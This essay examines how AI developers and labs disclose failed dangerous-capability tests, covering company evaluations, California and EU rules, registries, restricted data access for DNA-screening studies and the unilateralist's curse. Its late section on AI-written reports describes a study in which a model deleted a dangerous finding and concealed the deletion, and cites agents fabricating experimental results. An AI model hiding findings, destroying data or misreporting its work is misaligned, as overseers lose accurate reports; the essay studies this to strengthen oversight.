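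Epoch AI compared the companies' biology tests and found that benchmarks, which are sets of questions that a computer marks automatically, made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It considered benchmarks the only tests whose published results outsiders could clearly interpret, because outsiders could usually look at example questions. The companies published too little information about the other tests for outsiders to know what a given performance meant. But trials with people and assessments by experts can be closer to the real task, so benchmarks may be the least informative about danger even though their results are the easiest to check.

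The developers' main justification for withholding detail, given in the Forum's brief, is that a fuller account could help someone misuse a model. This is a fair reply to a demand for prompts or training methods, but it doesn't answer Stein-Perlman's central complaint. A company can explain what score would have worried it, and why, without helping an attacker. Companies may instead avoid naming a dangerous score because it would then be hard to dismiss the result if a later model reached it.

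Anthropic has conceded some of the criticism about weak testing. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as giving the model several tries or letting it reason step by step. The company believed it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models, and began tracking such gaps. In February 2026 it added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

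Those admissions are good evidence of candour, but they also show why a negative result reported without details of the test deserves limited trust. Readers of the earlier test scores could not have known that the model had worked without standard help unless the company told them. This is the strongest practical argument for a fixed template like STREAM's, which makes omissions visible.

### From inability to safeguards in biology

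In biology, developers have largely stopped claiming that their best models can't help a beginner with a known weapon. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out such help. Anthropic therefore released the model with what it calls ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger protections that include safety classifiers. In July 2025 OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

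Neither company had proved that its model was dangerous. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic called the possibility of AI helping people to make such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established". But both companies had decided that a series of failed attempts was no longer enough evidence of safety, so they acted as if the capability existed. This was reasonable, because a null result can be weak evidence. It also meant that they didn't have to prove the capability was absent before each release.

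But the change didn't remove the problem. A company that relies on safeguards has to show that attackers can't get around them, and much of the evidence is that testers tried and failed. This claim about what attackers can't do has the same weaknesses as a claim about what a model can't do. Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that it was difficult to set a precise target for how robust its safeguards should be.

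Publication is also riskier here, because an attacker who reads which ways of getting past a filter failed can immediately try others on a working product. But the developer, unlike biologists, can often fix a weakness within days. The Forum's rule that such weaknesses stay private until the developer has fixed them therefore resembles coordinated disclosure in computer security.

Safeguards can also fail for reasons that no attack would reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. From May 2025 until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on about 400,000 conversations a day with its contractors. Anyone who read during those months that filters made the models safe had an incomplete picture, however well the filters had done in tests. Anthropic's disclosure was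 useful because it corrected that picture, even though it came after the problem had ended.

Developers still claim that their models cannot help with some more advanced threats. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for the ability to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 for the ability to help create novel ones. It treats Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In the system card, Anthropic calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says it thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

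A model that significantly helps a strong team without replacing its experts falls below Anthropic's current threshold. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026, and a model now has to be able to take the place of the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The same model might have crossed the threshold in a version from March 2025, which referred to capabilities that could substantially increase what moderately resourced state programmes could develop.

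Anthropic said it made the revision to match the threat it was most concerned about. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable scenario to focus on, but worries about ignoring other routes. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous. Developers need to be able to correct a badly defined threshold. But a reader who sees "below the threshold" in two successive reports can't conclude that the danger is unchanged without comparing the definitions.

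The evidence for the CB-2 decision is also limited for such an important claim. For Mythos 5.1, the next version, the decision depended mostly on experts who found that the model lacked strategic judgement and original ideas. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In one automated test, the model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance worth about $50 to design genetic sequences. A well-funded team developing a novel weapon would spend far more.

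Anthropic did not report any outside assessment of the biological and chemical findings before releasing Mythos 5.1, although METR had looked at the model's ability to do AI research. The conclusion may well be correct, but it would be easier to believe if a body with access to the private evidence had confirmed it, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for details too sensitive to publish.

### What the law requires

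Company policies are voluntary, and companies can change them. California's SB 53, which took effect at the start of 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. By the time they release a new model, these companies must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

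A company can't leave out a finding that a dangerous capability is absent merely because it is negative, since it is still a result. But the summary can be short, and the law doesn't require companies to publish their elicitation methods, the number of trials or the score that would have worried them, or to involve an outside evaluator. A company could comply with a report that Stein-Perlman would find as unconvincing as those of 2025.

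SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. Keeping the original may prove the most useful requirement, because if a negative result turns out to be wrong, investigators can see what the company knew when it published the result.

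The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Even careful testers sometimes miss a capability, so without this exception a developer might prefer to publish no conclusion at all. But a developer that ran a weak test may also be able to use the exception by arguing that its conclusion was reasonable, particularly while the industry lacks an agreed standard for good testing.

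New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records of their tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. Hochul signed on the understanding that amendments would bring the law closer to California's. The record-keeping requirement would have addressed the main weakness of published negative results without making sensitive details public.

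The European Union distinguishes more sharply between what regulators see and what the public sees. Companies that sign the safety chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their most advanced models. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and includes test results, with samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These samples let officials see whether a model failed because it lacked knowledge, refused to answer or had trouble with its tools.

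The public receives much less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive information or anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

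The European arrangement is better designed for negative results. An official who reads the full record can challenge a weak test without showing attackers where the failed attempts left off. The arrangement's value depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to read these reports closely, and whether it tells the public when it disagrees. California's approach gives outsiders something to read immediately, but lets the company withhold most of what they would need to test its claim.

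## Partial release, and what silence gives away

A laboratory or company that publishes reassuring results but withholds worrying ones lets outsiders draw conclusions from its silence. If it normally announces when a test finds no dangerous capability, and then announces nothing after one test, people will suspect that the test found one. That suspicion is better founded the more reliably it has published its failed attempts.

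Suppose that 20% of tests for a dangerous capability find it, and that laboratories always withhold those results. Out of 100 tests, 20 are successes that stay secret. If laboratories publish 80% of the 80 failures, another 16 tests go unreported. A reader who knows that a laboratory ran a test and has heard nothing since should therefore put the chance that it found the capability at 20/36, or 56%. The last column of the table is for a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a test took place.

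| Share of failures published | Chance of a finding, if the reader knows there was a test | Chance of a finding, if the reader is unsure there was a test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 24% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 13% |
| 80% | 56% | 15% |
| All | 100% | 17% |

Consistently reporting failures therefore does the most damage when everyone knows about the test. It also puts pressure on other laboratories, because once most of those that failed have said so, the rest look suspicious. Any others that failed then have a reason to announce it too, and eventually only laboratories with something to hide stay silent.

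This kind of leak isn't always harmful. A government that guesses from a company's silence that a model has become dangerous can start preparing. But an attacker can make the same guess and be encouraged by it.

### Flerov's letter

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who had discovered spontaneous fission two years earlier, searched the journals for new work on fission. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union should start its own project. The library says Stalin promptly started one, but Soviet spies in Britain had also been reporting on the bomb, so the letter was probably not the only reason.

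Flerov could draw this conclusion because he knew how much physicists had been publishing before they stopped. He could not tell what they had found, because the Americans withheld good and bad results alike, including the measurement showing that graphite would work in a reactor. He could infer only that other countries thought the subject worth hiding. Selective silence would have revealed more. If the Americans had kept publishing papers about materials that didn't work but stopped mentioning graphite, a careful reader could have guessed which material to use.

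The International Atomic Energy Agency collects and analyses open scientific literature to help check that countries are keeping their nuclear commitments, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests adapting the practice to watch for forbidden AI research. The suggestion is meant to catch people who break the rules openly, for example by publishing their findings. But an agency that tracks a group's publications will also notice when the group stops publishing.

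### Deciding before the result is known

A laboratory can keep its silence from revealing a success by deciding whether to publish before it knows the result, and keeping to that decision whatever the result is. The alternative is to hide successes among unpublished failures. In the example, keeping the chance that an unpublished attempt succeeded down to 24% would mean withholding four failures out of five, including some that defenders could have used.

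The amount of detail in a report can also reveal a result. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers let developers publish less once a model has crossed a threshold, so a report that is much shorter than usual may be a sign that the model has crossed one.

Evaluators have begun to write disclosure rules in advance. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires independent evaluators to publish and follow a policy on the vulnerabilities they discover. Transluce, a group that tests AI systems, wrote its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to meet that requirement. When early notice is likely to reduce harm, Transluce tells developers about serious flaws before it tells the public, but it keeps its freedom to publish. The policy distinguishes security vulnerabilities, which have a feasible technical fix, from most problems with a model's behaviour.

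A policy of this kind applies when an evaluator finds a flaw. Someone who knows that an evaluation took place and hears nothing can't tell whether the evaluator found no flaws or is waiting for the developer to fix one. That ambiguity is useful, but it disappears if the evaluator starts to announce clean results immediately, because every delay then becomes a sign of a flaw.

### Registering tests in advance

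Medical researchers often register a trial before it begins so that they can't quietly drop an unwelcome result. Aaron Scher considered a similar register for AI safety in *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. Researchers would submit their plans to a journal that guaranteed to publish the results whatever they were. This could stop people repeating each other's failed experiments. Scher also thought that automated researchers might one day read thousands of minor negative results, more than a person could, and use them to forecast how AI systems will behave.

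A researcher who has registered an experiment should not have to publish a hazardous result, but failing to publish after registering may reveal that the result was hazardous. In the example, registration moves a reader from the last column of the table to the middle one. If laboratories publish every failure, the chance that a silent laboratory found the capability then rises from 17% to 100%.

Leaving hazardous projects off the register could also expose sensitive topics, because a newcomer with a sufficiently complete map of the field could look for areas where nobody reports work. Scher suspected that this argument is too broad, because it would count against any clear account of a research field. It is also weaker than the argument about registered tests that go unreported, since most of a field's many gaps exist because nobody was interested.

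Scher also worried about quality. A register would need reviewers to keep out incompetent work, and the people best able to review it may have better uses for their time. He concluded that the full scheme was probably not worthwhile, and preferred small grants for writing up negative results.

A confidential register would avoid some of these difficulties. A laboratory could file its plan with a government institute and report the result there, and the institute could confirm once a year that it had received every result it was due. Outsiders would know that nobody had hidden a test, without knowing which tests had found something. However, they would have to trust the institute, and its files would attract spies.

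### Outcomes without methods, and delay

The simplest rule that treats successes and failures alike is to publish every outcome but no methods. Readers then don't have to infer a success from silence, because the laboratory announces it. Whether this is wise depends on how much harm the news alone would do. News of another software flaw reveals little, but news that a laboratory has made a virus spread through the air could prompt other laboratories to attempt the same work, and nobody can withdraw that news.

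Withholding methods also protects less as AI improves. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes ReproBAIT, a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology models from limited published information. Some developers of these models release only part of the data or design, to limit misuse or to protect their business. The institute expects agents to get better at filling in the rest, which would undermine safeguards that depend on keeping a tool private. The danger is greatest for methods that worked, because an agent that rebuilds a failed method from a short description still has a method that failed, though it may be able to improve it.

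A laboratory that runs many tests can publish totals instead of individual results. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes this for reports of security incidents involving AI agents, because a detailed report may reveal confidential information. If a laboratory announces that it ran 40 tests in a year and 8 found something, outsiders can only give each test a 20% chance of being one of the 8. But a total that covers a single test reveals that test's result. Totals also leave out why the attempts failed, which is what defenders most need to know.

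Delaying publication hides whether an attempt succeeded only if the laboratory delays every result equally. If it publishes failures after three months and successes after twelve, everyone can tell by the fourth month that an unpublished result is a success. The same thing happens if the laboratory holds back successes until somebody has built a defence, because it has no such reason to hold back failures. Holding everything for twelve months would solve this, but by then many AI failures would be out of date.

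### Restricted access to DNA-screening results

In 2012 the US government could not find a workable way to give the details of the H5N1 papers only to the people who needed them. A team led by Microsoft has since restricted the details of a study in this way. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order includes part of something dangerous, such as a toxin. Beginning in late 2023, the team used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and found that the software missed many of the new versions.

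The team spent ten months working confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test and improve the software. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team modelled this on how computer security specialists handle unpatched flaws. The team's paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the improvements.

The authors consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts about how much to publish, and the advice conflicted. Some wanted everything public so that others could repeat the work. The authors described the problem in the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Researchers who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request,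 and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.

IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. It can release material when the risk has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft, which funded an endowment to keep the scheme running, believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

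The arrangement solves two problems that often make restricted sharing fail. Researchers don't have to judge every request themselves, and the data won't disappear when they change jobs. But few laboratories could pay for a permanent custodian, especially for a failed experiment. It also helped that the defenders were a few companies and software makers who could act on the details before publication. A health ministry that learns of a possible new virus has no comparable fix.

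A second study by much of the same team comes closer to a failed attempt. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could get redesigned proteins past the improved software by ordering the DNA in short pieces. They cut up the DNA for 5,505 proteins and ran the pieces through four screening tools. Two detected even very short pieces without further changes, and the other two did better once upgraded. They concluded that a determined attacker's orders would probably still be flagged.

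Part of the reason is that today's AI tools seem largely unable to produce working proteins that look very different from the originals. In the terms used for failed attempts, the attacker lacks an input that a better design tool could supply. Wittmann and colleagues therefore treat their reassuring result as temporary and call for new kinds of screening.

The team published this mostly reassuring result openly but again left the supplementary data with IBBIS. If it had restricted data only after bad results, readers could have inferred a bad result from the restriction alone. Because it used the same arrangement both times, they can't make that inference.

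Restricted access can also preserve mistakes. In 2013 scientists reported what they believed was a new form of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The journal agreed to let them withhold its genetic sequence until someone developed a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that a standard antitoxin neutralised it. Lewis and colleagues point out that secrecy had greatly reduced the number of groups able to work on countermeasures. A custodian like IBBIS makes it easier for others to check a result, if it gives access to sceptics as well as collaborators.

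### When any one holder can publish

A laboratory may withhold a result that somebody else with the same information then publishes. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people can each take an action alone, and each judges separately whether it would do good, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. The action can then go ahead even if most of them rightly think it harmful, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

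Suppose five laboratories hold the same record of a failed attempt, and the true value of publishing it is −1, a net harm. Each laboratory estimates that value with its own random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Any one laboratory has a 16% chance of publishing by mistake, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 58%.

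If all five laboratories have to agree, the likely error is publishing too little. Suppose now that the true value is +1, so publication would do good. Each laboratory has an 84% chance of recognizing this, but the chance that all five do is only 42%. A journal or review board that gives every member a veto will suppress many useful results.

The curse applies to failures, but its strength depends on publishers' incentives. Academics get little credit for a negative result and must spend weeks writing it up, so they may publish only if they expect a substantial benefit. An AI company may be eager to announce that its model can't help with a weapon, and may overlook a small expected harm. The table repeats the first calculation with different standards for publishing.

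| A laboratory publishes if its estimate is above | Chance that one laboratory publishes | Chance that at least one of five does |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (writing it up is a chore) | 2% | 11% |
| 0 | 16% | 58% |
| −0.5 (the result helps sell a product) | 31% | 84% |

These figures assume independent errors. Laboratories that trained the same people and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the curse. Publishing a failure also usually does less harm than publishing a success, so less is lost when the most optimistic laboratory is wrong. The exception is a record that shows a skilled reader how close the attempt came.

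Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to other people's restraint instead of relying only on their own judgement. A laboratory could ask the others before publishing, or let a shared body decide. This is easiest when the laboratories know of one another, as flu researchers did in 2012, and hardest when rival companies have separately run the same test in secret.

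Publishing failures can cause a related harm even when every laboratory judges its own results correctly. If five laboratories are known to be working on the same question, and four publish failures that are harmless on their own, readers can infer from the fifth's silence that it has probably succeeded. The laboratories can prevent this only by agreeing on a reporting rule before any of them has a result.

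### Reports written by AI agents

All of these remedies assume that the people responsible for publishing know what happened, which becomes less certain as AI agents do more of the testing and writing. In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua studied what models do when they have found something dangerous. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent, that it had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime, and that it had to report its progress to an organisation. They added that the reports often leaked to the military.

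Each scenario contained one main finding and two or three others from mathematics, biology or physics. The prompts never mentioned weapons or labelled anything as dangerous, so the model had to work out whether any of the findings were dangerous. One of the findings was a fast way of factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes it also deleted the result. In one episode it destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof, read some routine files and reported the ordinary findings without mentioning the proof or its deletion. The other models tested, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding and always disclosed the deletion when they did.

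Human scientists have destroyed hazardous results too, and wanting to keep a discovery from an army may be a decent motive. But the model also kept it from the people who might have had to prepare a defence, and they could not have known there was anything to ask about. The Fable, Opus and Astra approach is much better, because an agent that reports a deletion lets its employer decide what to do next.

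The scenario was artificial, and a warning about leaks to the military gives a model an unusually strong reason to withhold, so the 93% figure should not be read as a rate for ordinary research. But if an agent does behave this way, a clean report from it is weak evidence that it found nothing dangerous. Suppose again that 20% of tests find a dangerous capability. If agents leave out 93% of these findings, a report that mentions nothing dangerous lowers the chance that the test found one only from 20% to 19%. If they leave out 5%, the chance falls to about 1%.

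Agents can also report failures that never took place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) collects the evidence. In one benchmark, about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid experimental results, though that was in 2025, with older agents. Another study recorded 114 breaches of research integrity, most of them claims of work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its own records. If an agent writes "50 attempts, no successes" after making only 10, it gives readers false reassurance, and no statistical test of the published figures could detect the false report.

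*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides some evidence to the contrary. Researchers read the raw records and all the code from two projects in which agents wrote full papers, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. To the reviewers' surprise, the agents had dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. However, two projects are too few to establish how often agents misreport their work, and neither involved a discovery that an agent might have thought dangerous.

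The reviewers could reach that conclusion because they had the logs. An organisation that uses agents to test for dangerous capabilities should record the agents' actions where the agents can't edit or delete them, and have people or separate systems check a sample of the reports against the records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* treats what to log, preserve and disclose as open research questions, and notes that agents may change their behaviour depending on whether someone files a report. The logs are a full record of every failed attempt, so they need the same protection as any other such record.

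### Two invented cases

A national railway hires a security firm to find out whether an outsider could send two trains onto the same stretch of track. In five weeks the firm gets from the office network into the control room's computers, but it can't set conflicting signals. Relays beside the track are wired so that the signals can never both be green, whatever commands the computers send. The attempt fails because the task is impossible, at least until the railway replaces the relays with software.

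Meanwhile an AI developer spends two weeks trying to get its newest model to plan the production of a known biological weapon. The model manages the early stages and then loses track of its plan. The attempt needed a model that is better at long tasks, and it may also have been too short, since an attacker could spend more than two weeks. Both organisations can report that they tried and failed, but they should not release the same things.

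| What could be released | Railway | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| That there was an attempt | Public, once the railway has closed the route into its control room | Public, on a date fixed before the test |
| The outcome | Public, with the reason | Public, with the number of tries and the score that would have caused concern |
| The general method | Public | Hours spent and kinds of tool public; elicitation techniques to a government institute and an outside evaluator |
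| The full record | The railway, its safety regulator and the national computer emergency team | The same institute and evaluator |
| Reusable materials | The railway only | No copies; the institute can run its own tests on the developer's servers |

The railway's explanation is worth publishing because another railway that was about to scrap its relays will learn what they protect against, while an attacker will learn mainly to try something else. The route into the control room, however, calls for ordinary coordinated disclosure, because that part of the attempt succeeded.

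The developer's public report covers how far to trust the test in more detail than how the test worked. Publishing the transcript would provide the best evidence that the model came close, but it would also give others a plan they could finish with next year's model. The institute and the evaluator can instead read the transcript and say publicly whether they agree with the developer's conclusion.

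The two also need different rules about silence. Few people know when a railway commissions a test like this, so the firm can publish a failure and keep quiet about a success without revealing much, as long as it doesn't routinely announce failures. But everyone knows that the developer tests each new model, so it has to commit beforehand to publishing the outcome either way. Otherwise, readers would learn nearly as much from a missing result as from an announcement, with none of the context.

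Each report should state when it stops being valid. The railway's report is valid until somebody removes the relays, and the developer's until the developer has a stronger model or a better way of using the old one. The developer should therefore repeat the test at each release. If the model then succeeds, the developer can announce that the earlier result no longer applies without publishing any of the plan.
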